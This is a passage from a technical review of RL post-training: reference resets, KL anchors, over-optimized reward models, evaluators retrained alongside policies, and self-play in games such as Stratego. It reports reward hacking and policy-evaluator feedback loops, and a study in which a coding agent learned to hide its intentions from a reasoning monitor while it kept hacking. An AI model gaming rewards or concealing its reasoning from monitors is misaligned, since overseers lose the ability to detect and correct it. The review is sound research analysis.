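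A small example shows how. Suppose the best response has probability 0.17 and reward 1, a slightly worse one has probability 0.80 and reward 0.99, and a bad one has probability 0.03 and reward 0. The average reward is 0.962. In the simplest form of policy gradient, each response's score inside the model changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage over this average:

best: 0.17 × 0.038 ≈ 0.006

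slightly worse: 0.80 × 0.028 ≈ 0.022

bad: 0.03 × (−0.962) ≈ −0.029

The slightly worse response gains more than three times as much as the best one, only because the policy already generates it more often. After rescaling, the best response becomes less likely, even though the average reward rises. As the best response becomes rarer, its gradient weakens and learning stalls.

The paper proves that this can become extreme. For any small ε, there is a problem on which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response, yet training takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to get within ε of the maximum reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not help. A strong penalty keeps the policy from getting close to the maximum, and a penalty weak enough to allow this also lets the probability of the best response fall to nearly zero first.

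With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small improvement. If every round comes close enough to its exact solution, the reward after T rounds is within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. At β = 1 and C = 6, the reward is within 0.025 of the maximum after a hundred rounds. But by the paper's formula, each of those rounds would have to end within about 0.00000005 nats of its exact solution. The full guarantees, which include the number of training steps, cover only a simplified model that learns weights on top of fixed features.

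This collapse cannot happen on a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, because the average reward then equals the probability of a best response. It requires partial credit, or many prompts whose updates to the shared weights conflict. NVIDIA's code reward was the share of tests passed, so a program that passes most of them could crowd out a correct one, as in the example. *Scaling Up RL* has no measurements that show whether this caused the drop on Codeforces.

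The guarantee also applies to whatever reward the policy trains on. If that reward is a flawed proxy, resets preserve the policy's access to the highest-scoring responses, including any that exploit the proxy's errors.

### Resets and reward-model accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets can nonetheless help when the proxy reward is flawed. They assume that the true reward changes gradually, so similar responses deserve similar scores. If the proxy scores two similar responses very differently, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy that relies on such a sharp peak in the proxy should lose a lot of reward when its weights change slightly, while a policy on a broad plateau should not. They therefore expect the proxy to be more accurate on plateaus. Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, so for language models it mainly motivates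 the experiments.

Ackermann and colleagues ran their main experiments with the same Reddit summaries and gold reward model as their DPO comparison. They reset the reference every 200 steps, whereas NVIDIA reset it when progress stopped, and they tracked how Pythia 1B changed between resets. To measure sharpness, they perturbed the policy's weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in reward. To measure the reward model's accuracy, they used the gold model to label pairs of the policy's current summaries, then calculated the reward model's loss on those labels.

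After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell. The steps after the reward levels off therefore seem useful, because they produce a next reference whose responses the reward model scores more accurately. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but rounds of 400 steps required too much total compute.

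### Testing a weaker penalty

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 1B, resetting the reference did more than loosen the penalty, because a smaller β with a frozen reference did not work as well. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a frozen reference at β = 0.06, which has the same exact solution as five rounds at β = 0.3 by the β/k equivalence. At step 1,200, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, as expected from the equivalence, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Six rounds of 200 steps had finished by then, so the exact match would be β = 0.05. That was one of six values from 0.03 to 0.08 that they tried with the frozen reference, and none matched the gold reward that resets achieved.

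Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty in stages, using β/i in round i. In theory, this gives each round the same target as resetting would. It did clearly better than a constant β but worse than resets. They think resets work better because a reset reference keeps the policy near the region the previous round found, where the reward model is accurate, while a weaker penalty toward the original model lets the policy move away in any direction.

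This is strong evidence that the path matters, at least for one small model on one task. It also complicates the worked example in the first section, where resets led straight to the response that the proxy wrongly rewarded. That example assumes that each round reaches its exact solution. Real rounds stop earlier, and the reference can affect which of the many policies with a similar proxy reward they stop at.

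### Mixed results across models and tasks

The table shows how often the judge preferred each policy's responses to the reference responses in the dataset. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano provided the training preferences and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization as a replacement for the penalty.

| Task and policy | No penalty | Frozen reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
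|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | – | 62.2% | 78.1% | – |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | – | 68.5% | 76.4% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | – | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | – | 82.5% | 82.0% | – |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

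On summaries, resets added between 8 and 16 points for three of the four models and nothing for the one that was already best. On AlpacaFarm, they made little difference to the two smaller models and lowered the largest model's score by 3.6 points. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped them early based on the win rate during training. This could put resets at a disadvantage, since they should help most in the later rounds.

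Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, training a new starting model and reward model each time. The frozen reference won twice, by 25.1% to 22.3% and by 27.6% to 27.1%. Resets won the third time, by 42.4% to 38.5%, when the reward model was the most accurate of the three. The averages are almost identical. Three repeats are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect these results if resets mainly let the policy move further from its starting point, which helps when the reward model is accurate.

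*ARMOR* (2026) describes another case where a newer reference was not enough. The experiment started from the best checkpoint of a run that had begun to over-optimize, and used that checkpoint as the new reference. This worked better than anchoring to the base model, which made performance fall quickly, but the policy still stagnated with the newer reference across a range of KL coefficients. *ARMOR* attributes the stagnation to the fact that the penalty does not cover good responses the policy has stopped writing. It proposes adding older samples to the training data as anchors.

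Gradient regularization removes the reference model. It penalizes the squared length of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward plateaus directly instead of waiting for each round to settle. The method calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to adjust the update. In the MATH experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was negligible. Gradient regularization had the best AlpacaFarm score at every model size, and with the GSM8K judge it reached 67.8% on the larger model, compared with 55.5% for the frozen reference. However, a proxy can also have a broad plateau of wrong answers. Nothing would then pull the policy back, and the small gradient would wrongly suggest that training was going well.

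### Accumulated tilt and a second anchor

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on a moving reference alone. They study diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. By the same algebra as the β/k equivalence, the policy's total tilt toward high reward is K/β after K rounds. They argue that an averaged reference only slows the growth of this tilt, because it doesn't pull the policy back to its starting point.

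They tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with a text-recognition program providing the reward. When the averaged reference followed the policy quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL from the pretrained model became large and erratic. The images degenerated into plain words on flat backgrounds, which the program still scored highly.

Their remedy adds a second penalty toward a fixed model. The algebra of the geometric mixture in the first section shows what such an anchor does in the ideal case. With coefficient β toward the moving reference and β₀ toward the starting model, the total tilt after k rounds is

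(1/β₀) · ( 1 − ( β/(β + β₀) )ᵏ )

With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.1, the tilt is about 6.1 after ten rounds, compared with 10 for plain resets. The fixed anchor keeps the total from ever exceeding 10, and the moving reference determines how quickly it approaches that limit.

Zhu and colleagues changed the standard anchor in two ways. They used the pretrained model with guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, because the model is a poor reference without it. They also multiplied the anchor's strength by each image's reward. This left low-reward images free to change and most strongly constrained high-reward images, where the policy might be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

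The table compares several methods on text drawing. ImageReward is a model of human preferences that played no part in this training.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, moving reference | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, moving reference and fixed anchor | 0.92 | 0.87 |

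DiffusionNFT rendered text most accurately but had by far the worst image quality, even though Zhu and colleagues used an early checkpoint from before the damage became severe. The methods differ in more than their references, so the comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect. Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty preserved image quality slightly better than the combined method. Zhu and colleagues claim that the combined method's advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed.

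How much a frozen reference limits learning probably depends on the length of the run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes language-model training runs that went wrong on one or a few GPUs, including one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Many runs at that scale may end before a frozen reference limits learning, so keeping one would do little harm. NVIDIA's researchers started resetting the reference after a much longer run had stopped improving.

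## Reward models, critics and judges retrained alongside the policy

In most of the runs described so far, the evaluator (the reward model, rule or judge that scores responses) stayed fixed even when the reference moved. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like the data the reward model was trained on. Developers usually address this by keeping the policy close to a frozen reference, but they can instead let the policy move and retrain the evaluator as the policy changes.

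The evaluator's new training signal can come from a source outside the loop, such as people, a larger model or the result of running a program. It can also come from the evaluator itself, which grades the policy's outputs and then trains on its own grades, much as the self-rewarding models did, but only an outside signal can correct the evaluator's confident mistakes.

### Fresh labels for the latest responses

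The worked example in the first section shows why new outside labels should help. In that example, the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong response that the starting model wrote only 1% of the time. If labelers compare pairs of the starting model's responses, only about 2% of the pairs include both the wrong response and another kind. After two rounds of training, the policy gives the wrong response 26% of the time, so 38% of pairs include both. Optimization makes the error common enough for labelers to see, and a reward model retrained on their comparisons can learn to score it lower.

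Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better response. They trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these choices, starting from the same checkpoint each time. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most of the results are averages over eight random seeds.

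The experiments varied the preference data, the way reward models from different rounds were combined, and the policy's starting weights. For the comparison of preference data, the policy restarted from the supervised model in every round. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance, whichever data was used. Pooling the preferences from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 preferences did worse, and sampling 1,000 from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest.

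Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the amount of data, which is four times as large by the fourth round. They did not compare pooling with 4,000 new preferences from the latest policy, so the experiment cannot show whether older preferences help for any reason other than adding data. The worked example suggests that they do. A policy that restarts from the supervised model goes through every stage of training again, so the reward model has to score early responses accurately as well as late ones. After four rounds in the example, fewer than 1% of pairs compare the vague response with the good one, down from 16% at the start. A reward model trained only on those late pairs would learn to penalize the wrong response, but would learn little about whether the vague response or the good one is better.

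Combining the reward models helped less than pooling their data. Averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far worked about as well as using the latest one alone. With proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

With pooled data and restarts, the proxy's average score came closer to the gold score in each round, but the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimization remained. Wolf and colleagues also found over-optimization that the averages did not show. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL in every round.

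### Restarting, continuing and interpolating

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. The policy over-optimized in the first two rounds, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled their preference data in the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to falling entropy. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time leaves little variation for reinforcement learning to use. It probably also makes the new labels less useful, since comparing two almost identical responses gives the reward model little information.

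They also tried a compromise, which starts each round partway between the weights at the beginning and the end of the previous one:

θ_new start = (1 − η) · θ_old start + η · θ_old end

Setting η = 1 continues from the last policy, and η = 0 restarts from the supervised model. Interpolation improved the gold reward steadily each round but did not catch up with restarting, and seeds that had badly over-optimized did not recover. Interpolation did better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds than they ran.

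These results show little about the KL penalty, because β was only 0.0001. A policy 200 nats from its reference lost 0.02 points of reward, and many policies moved at least that far. With interpolation, each round's starting point was also its reference, so the reference changed between rounds. But at this β the choice of reference can hardly have mattered, so the difference came from the starting weights.

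Restarting the policy each round limits drift without a penalty term. It discards everything the last policy learned, including its exploits, but keeps the improvements to the reward model and its data. Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments fit this pattern, since restarting from the initial model almost stopped the amplification of traits. But the policy has to relearn everything in each round, which limits how far it can improve.

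### Whether a frozen evaluator goes stale

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, show that a frozen evaluator can hold a policy back even when nobody is worried about exploits. Their evaluator observes a policy in a few short test scenarios and predicts the total reward, or return, that it will earn from other starting points. They train the policy to earn a high return and also to be easy to predict, by maximizing

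J − c · E

where J is the expected return, E is the mean squared error of the predictions, and c sets the importance of accuracy. They prove that if the evaluator is fixed, raising c can never raise the return. The best policy for the larger c has an error at least as low as the best policy for the smaller c. If it also had a higher return, it would have been the better choice for the smaller c as well, which is a contradiction.

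In three small video games, with 20 seeds each, raising c under a frozen evaluator reduced both the error and the return. The policy could reduce the error only by moving to behavior that the evaluator happened to predict well. A KL penalty similarly trades improvement for reliable scores. When Deshmukh and colleagues updated the evaluator during training, the returns were close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning and the error generally stayed low. In three simulated robot tasks, returns were between 99.9% and 105.2% of the ordinary level. The evaluator could stay accurate as the policy changed because each update fitted its predictions to the returns the policy had earned.

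Language-model agents offer a more complicated case. ECHO, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, developed, trains an agent together with a critic, a model that writes feedback on the agent's attempts. The agent attempts a task and receives a score s between 0 and 1 from an external reward. The critic writes eight separate critiques, and the agent tries again with each of them. The critic's reward for a critique depends on the score s′ of the attempt that follows:

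log( (1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1) )

The critic earns 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas rewarding the plain difference would give 0.05 for both. The formula therefore encourages the critic to find the last small flaws in good attempts.

Li and colleagues then froze the critic and left everything else the same. The environments are an online shop (WebShop), text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and question answering by search (DeepSearch). GRPO, the ordinary training method in the table, uses no critic.

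| Policy and method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, updated critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, updated critic | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

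Freezing the critic lowered every score, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. On SciWorld, both models did about ten points worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that outdated feedback misleads the agent there because the tasks are long and mistakes are hard to locate.

They attribute the losses to staleness, but the frozen critic apparently kept the base model's weights, so it may have given poor feedback from the start. As an agent, the smaller base model scored only 4.5 on SciWorld before training. A fairer test would train a critic for part of the run and then freeze it. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic looked strong at first and fell behind later, which is consistent with staleness, but a trained critic that kept improving would produce the same curves.

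Li and colleagues' other evidence is that the agent's mistakes changed during training. Another model wrote a short diagnosis of each failed attempt, and they compared the diagnoses from early, middle and late checkpoints. The typical failures shifted most clearly in WebShop and DeepSearch, and overlapped more in ALFWorld and SciWorld. However, freezing the critic did by far the most damage in SciWorld, whereas it should have done the most in WebShop and DeepSearch if staleness were the whole explanation.

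*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) has a better test of staleness, because its old evaluator had already been trained for the job. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. A second model, the generator, reads all eight and writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A frozen verifier checks every response against every criterion, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

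After one round of training the generator and then the policy, the experiment trained the generator further on either the original policy's responses or the current policy's. Training on the original policy's responses helped less and sometimes made the generator worse. The current policy also improved more on four tests of open-ended writing when the updated generator supervised it than when the previous one did. The updated generator had received more training, but the first comparison suggests that extra training on old responses would not have been enough.

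The method produces large overall gains. The table compares it with fixed criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone. Both policies started from Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers.

| Supervision | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Fixed criteria | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
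| Updated generator | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the lead over fixed criteria was 3.4 to 13.0 points. But this comparison does not isolate the benefit of updating the evaluator, because the generator, unlike the larger model, had access to the responses and was trained to write criteria.

### Training an evaluator on its own verdicts

DynamicRubric's generator learns partly without outside labels. If a share p of the responses meet a criterion, the generator's reward for it is p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them do. A criterion that every response meets gets no reward, because it cannot help train the policy to favor one response over another. But swapping every yes and no verdict leaves p(1 − p) unchanged, so this reward cannot teach the generator which group of responses is better. The method therefore adds a fixed dataset in which each prompt comes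 with seven ranked responses. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's responses, and gets a higher reward if those criteria also put the ranked responses in the right order.

In an ablation, the outside rankings seemed to matter little. The generator's average accuracy on six tests of preference judgment was 58.1% with both signals, 56.9% without the rankings and 52.7% with the rankings alone. However, a tie for first place counts as an error on these tests. The untrained generator averaged 37.8%, and on JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two responses, it scored 36.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A reward for separating responses would raise such scores even if it broke ties at random. On one test with longer lists of responses, accuracy at picking the best response rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of the whole ranking rose only from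 0.894 to 0.898.

The generator and verifier could also tell good outputs from bad to some extent before this training began, and they had little time to lose that ability in a short experiment. The ablation therefore does not show that a long loop would be safe without rankings.

This kind of evaluator also makes the reward curve almost useless for tracking progress. Because the generator is rewarded most for criteria that half of the responses meet, the policy's average score tends to stay near one half even if every response is getting better or worse. Only a test outside the training loop would reveal progress or harmful drift.

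In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further with SAVE, a method that retrains a reward model with no new outside labels. SAVE adds a component that predicts the reward model's average score for each prompt. Responses that score well above this prediction become positive examples, and those well below it become negative ones. SAVE then trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart, while training the policy on the updated scores. The table shows the reward model's average accuracy on six outside benchmarks. Each column uses responses from a different policy.

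| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SAVE | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing outside preferences | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Highest-scoring response paired with lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's average score in place of the prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |

Self-training improved the reward model by about one point at best, and a seemingly small change to the method made it seven points worse. Because every self-trained version learned from its own verdicts, growing agreement with those verdicts would not have shown which one was losing accuracy, but the outside benchmarks did. Wang and colleagues say that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest brings no gain because it widens the gap between their scores even when the two are equally good, which teaches the reward model to rely on superficial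 differences.

The SAVE paper interprets the results for the frozen policy as evidence that an improving policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses. The effect is small, and with Qwen3-4B about two-thirds of it comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. The starting reward model had also been trained on a large set of outside preferences, so SAVE refined what that training had produced and did not fully replace outside labels.

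After SAVE finished, the improved reward model worked better for training a new policy than it had during joint training. With Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% with joint training and 54.2% for a new policy trained with the finished reward model. With Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%. Restarting the policy seems to help here too, although the differences are modest and a language model was the judge.

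### Drift when one model learns both jobs

A single model can also learn both to solve problems and to evaluate solutions. SPARK, a method first developed for reasoning tasks, uses the policy's own answers to train it to judge and correct answers. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) adapted it to programming in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with a reward based mainly on the share of unit tests passed. One run used only this reward, while the other added a second phase to each iteration that trained the same weights to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed ones.

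Both runs had a KL penalty toward the frozen base model. Batjargal and Tomuro tested the resulting models on 100 other MBPP problems and on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests.

| Run and iteration | Training problems | Held-out MBPP | HumanEval | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.4 | 79.6 | 0 |
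| Execution only, 4 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 81.6 | 0.0023 |
| Execution only, 5 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 79.6 | 0.0024 |
| With judging and repair, 1 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 0.0003 |
| With judging and repair, 5 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 77.1 | 0.0822 |
| With judging and repair, 6 | 69.6 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 0.0957 |

At iteration 5, the run with the extra tasks was about 34 times as far from the base model as the execution-only run. Its pass rate on the training problems reached 69.6% one iteration later, but its HumanEval score was 77.4%, below the base model's 79.6%. The programs it wrote during training shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 86, while those from the execution-only run stayed near 180.

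GRPO code usually reports KL as an average per token. If the small values here are per-token averages, the total KL for a typical program at iteration 5 is nearly 8 nats with the extra tasks and about 0.4 nats without them.

The penalty did not prevent the drift, even though β was higher with the extra tasks (0.03) than without them (0.02). A likely reason is that the penalty applied only while the model was learning to write programs, so changes to the shared weights during the judging and repair phase were not penalized. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the different kinds of target pulled the weights in conflicting directions, since a comparison is answered with a single token and a programming problem with a whole program. They suggest training separate sets of weights for the two jobs, but did not test this.

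The KL gap and the shorter programs are clearer evidence than the benchmark scores. The study used one 3-billion-parameter model and one random seed, and the fall on HumanEval amounts to about four problems. The run with the extra tasks also made more updates, and no control run made the same number. The extra tasks did not raise the training score faster. The execution-only run was ahead by 1.5 points at iteration 5, before a server failure stopped it from completing iteration 6. The model did not improve at repair either, fixing 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

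The pass rate on the training problems was highest at the end of the run, so a developer who watched only that metric would have thought the final policy was the best. The KL from the frozen base model showed how far the policy had moved, and the HumanEval results suggested that the change was not an improvement. Resetting the reference after each iteration would have restarted the KL from zero and hidden most of that distance.

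### Shared mistakes and outside grounding

In the code study, the reward came only from the tests, not from the model's own judgments. If the evaluator sets the reward and also learns from its own verdicts, the policy and evaluator can converge on responses that score well without being good. This is sometimes called collusion, though neither model needs to plan it. If the policy finds a response that the evaluator overrates, the evaluator trains on it as a good example and scores it even higher. The policy then produces it more often, which gives the evaluator more such examples to train on.

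In the first section's worked example, the wrong response scores far above the starting policy's average, so SAVE's rule would make it a positive example in the first round. New outside labels would instead mark it as worse than the good response, and it would receive more of these labels as it became more common.

Moya and colleagues' argument about automatic checks also applies here, because the policy and the evaluator would get the same updates whichever responses were correct. Retraining the evaluator on its own verdicts adds no information about which responses are correct. It can only help the evaluator apply what it has already learned more consistently, which may explain why SAVE's gains were small.

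In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list three causes: strong optimization, the loss of information when many human criteria become a single score, and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator. They argue that repeated rounds of this adaptation often stabilize an evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. The policy also adapts to a better evaluator, so the process continues. They describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking. Once the monitor's verdicts became part of the training signal, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to hack.

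Outside grounding gives the evaluator evidence that it and the policy cannot produce by agreeing with each other. ECHO's critic, for instance, is rewarded only if the next attempt gets a higher score from the environment, so it gains nothing from praising a bad attempt. But the critic and agent depend on the same score, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that both could learn to exploit its flaws.

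The protection also depends on which responses the outside evidence covers. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, new labels covered the latest policy's responses, so any exploit that became common would soon appear in the data. DynamicRubric's outside rankings cover an existing set of responses, so they may not correct an exploit that none of those responses contains. Its developers use the method to train the model that answers questions in WeChat's search engine, where they refresh the rankings to keep the evaluator's feedback steering the model toward better answers. They report that the new model increased searches, time spent and positive user reactions, but those are also proxies for answer quality.

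Program tests are also outside evidence, but a policy can overfit to a small set of them. Batjargal and Tomuro cite a 2026 study of self-improving code agents in which 73.8% of attempts to optimize GPU programs raised the reward without a matching improvement on held-out tests, so it is important to keep some outside evidence out of training. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the preferences and to measure the results. That is reasonable in a simulation, where the gold model defines quality, but if developers reuse their labelers or judge in this way, any bias in those evaluators will raise both the reward and the measured quality.

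## Self-play with fixed and moving anchors

Any of the evaluators in the previous section could be wrong, but in a board game the rules decide who wins, so a policy can train on the true reward. It usually trains by self-play, playing against copies of itself so that its opponent gets stronger as it does. Whether a reference model helps, and whether it should stay fixed, depends on whether the rules capture everything people want from the policy.

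Self-play usually aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's current strategy, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The game's rules determine the equilibria, the guaranteed minimum, and the exploitability of any pair of strategies without any reference model.

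### How a frozen reference shifts the solution

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses one if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time, but plain self-play doesn't settle there. If player 1 favors heads, player 2 learns to favor tails, so player 1 moves to tails, and so on. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a common family of learning rules keeps cycling like this in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium mixes all the available actions. The average strategy over a run does approach the equilibrium, but averaging a neural network's past policies is difficult.

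A penalty for moving away from a reference stops the cycling. It subtracts η·log(π/ρ) from each player's reward, where η corresponds to the KL coefficient β, and adds the opponent's penalty to keep the game zero-sum. Learning converges to the equilibrium of this modified game, which generally differs from the original game's. When both players choose heads half the time, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so either player can reduce its penalty by shifting toward the action the reference favors.

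In one example from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), the reference chooses heads 99.9% of the time for both players. With a penalty strength of η = 0.2, player 1 ends up choosing heads 89.6% of the time and player 2 26.3%. An opponent who noticed this could win an average of 0.79 points per game from player 1 by always choosing tails. If the penalty were ten times weaker, player 1 would still choose heads about 53.5% of the time, and learning would be slower and less stable.

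Perolat and colleagues remove the bias by making this solution the next reference, solving the new penalized game, and repeating. The table's round 1 figures are theirs, and the later rounds follow from the same equations. The worst-case loss is the average number of points a player would lose per game to a perfectly adapted opponent.

| Round | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads | Player 1's worst-case loss | Player 2's worst-case loss |
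|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 38.6% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 47.7% | 50.1% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 50.5% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With a frozen reference, training would stay at round 1 however long it continued.

Repeated resets ended badly in the first section's worked example, where every round multiplied the policy by the same factor. They work here because the value of an action depends on the opponent. If Qⱼ is an action's average payoff against the opponent's strategy in round j, the strategy after k rounds is

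πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp( (Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₖ)/η )

When player 1 plays heads too often, player 2 moves to tails, heads starts to lose, and the sum for heads falls again. Once both players choose heads half the time, the two actions earn the same and further resets change nothing.

In 2020, Perolat and colleagues proved that this procedure converges if every round reaches its solution. The KL from the equilibrium to the current strategies, summed over both players, falls each round by at least the KL between the new strategies and the old ones. In the example, it falls from 5.5 nats to 0.6, then 0.03, then 0.001. In matching pennies, the procedure converges to the equilibrium of the real game. The ideal loop of iterated preference optimization satisfies the same inequality, but it converges to whatever policy the labels favor, whether or not that policy is right.

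### DeepNash

DeepNash, a program from DeepMind, applies this procedure to Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. The game has far more possible courses than Go, and each player sees only the positions of the opponent's pieces until they fight. DeepNash learned without any human games, by repeating three steps:

1. Add the penalty toward the current reference to the reward.
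2. Train the network by self-play on this modified game until it roughly settles.
3. Make the result the new reference and return to step 1.

The reference changed every 10,000 training steps at first and later every 100,000, for well over a hundred resets in about 7.2 million steps. The value of η stayed at 0.2 throughout. To make each reset gentler, the new reference was a running average of the policy that gave the newest network a weight of 0.001 at each step. The penalty also shifted gradually from the old reference to the new one during the first half of each round.

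In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42 of them. This put it third in Gravon's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had played in training.

These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the resets contributed. Perolat and colleagues also trained DeepNash to drop very unlikely actions and filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play. Without these steps, a patient opponent could make waiting moves until DeepNash happened to blunder. The team couldn't measure exploitability, because finding the best reply to a Stratego strategy takes too much computation. But the results show that a policy can start from random play, end very far from its first reference, and play much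 better as a result.

### What remains of the first reference

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the rules don't determine which one self-play should find. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the first player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from 0 to 1/3 of the time and still play an equilibrium strategy, provided the rest of the strategy is adjusted to match. All of these equilibria give the same average result against a perfect opponent.

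Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested whether the initial reference determines which equilibrium self-play finds. Without resets, initial references that bluffed 3% and 30% of the time produced trained policies that bluffed at those same rates. Resetting every 10 iterations narrowed the gap from 27.0 to 24.9 percentage points, with the trained policies bluffing 6.9% and 31.8% of the time.

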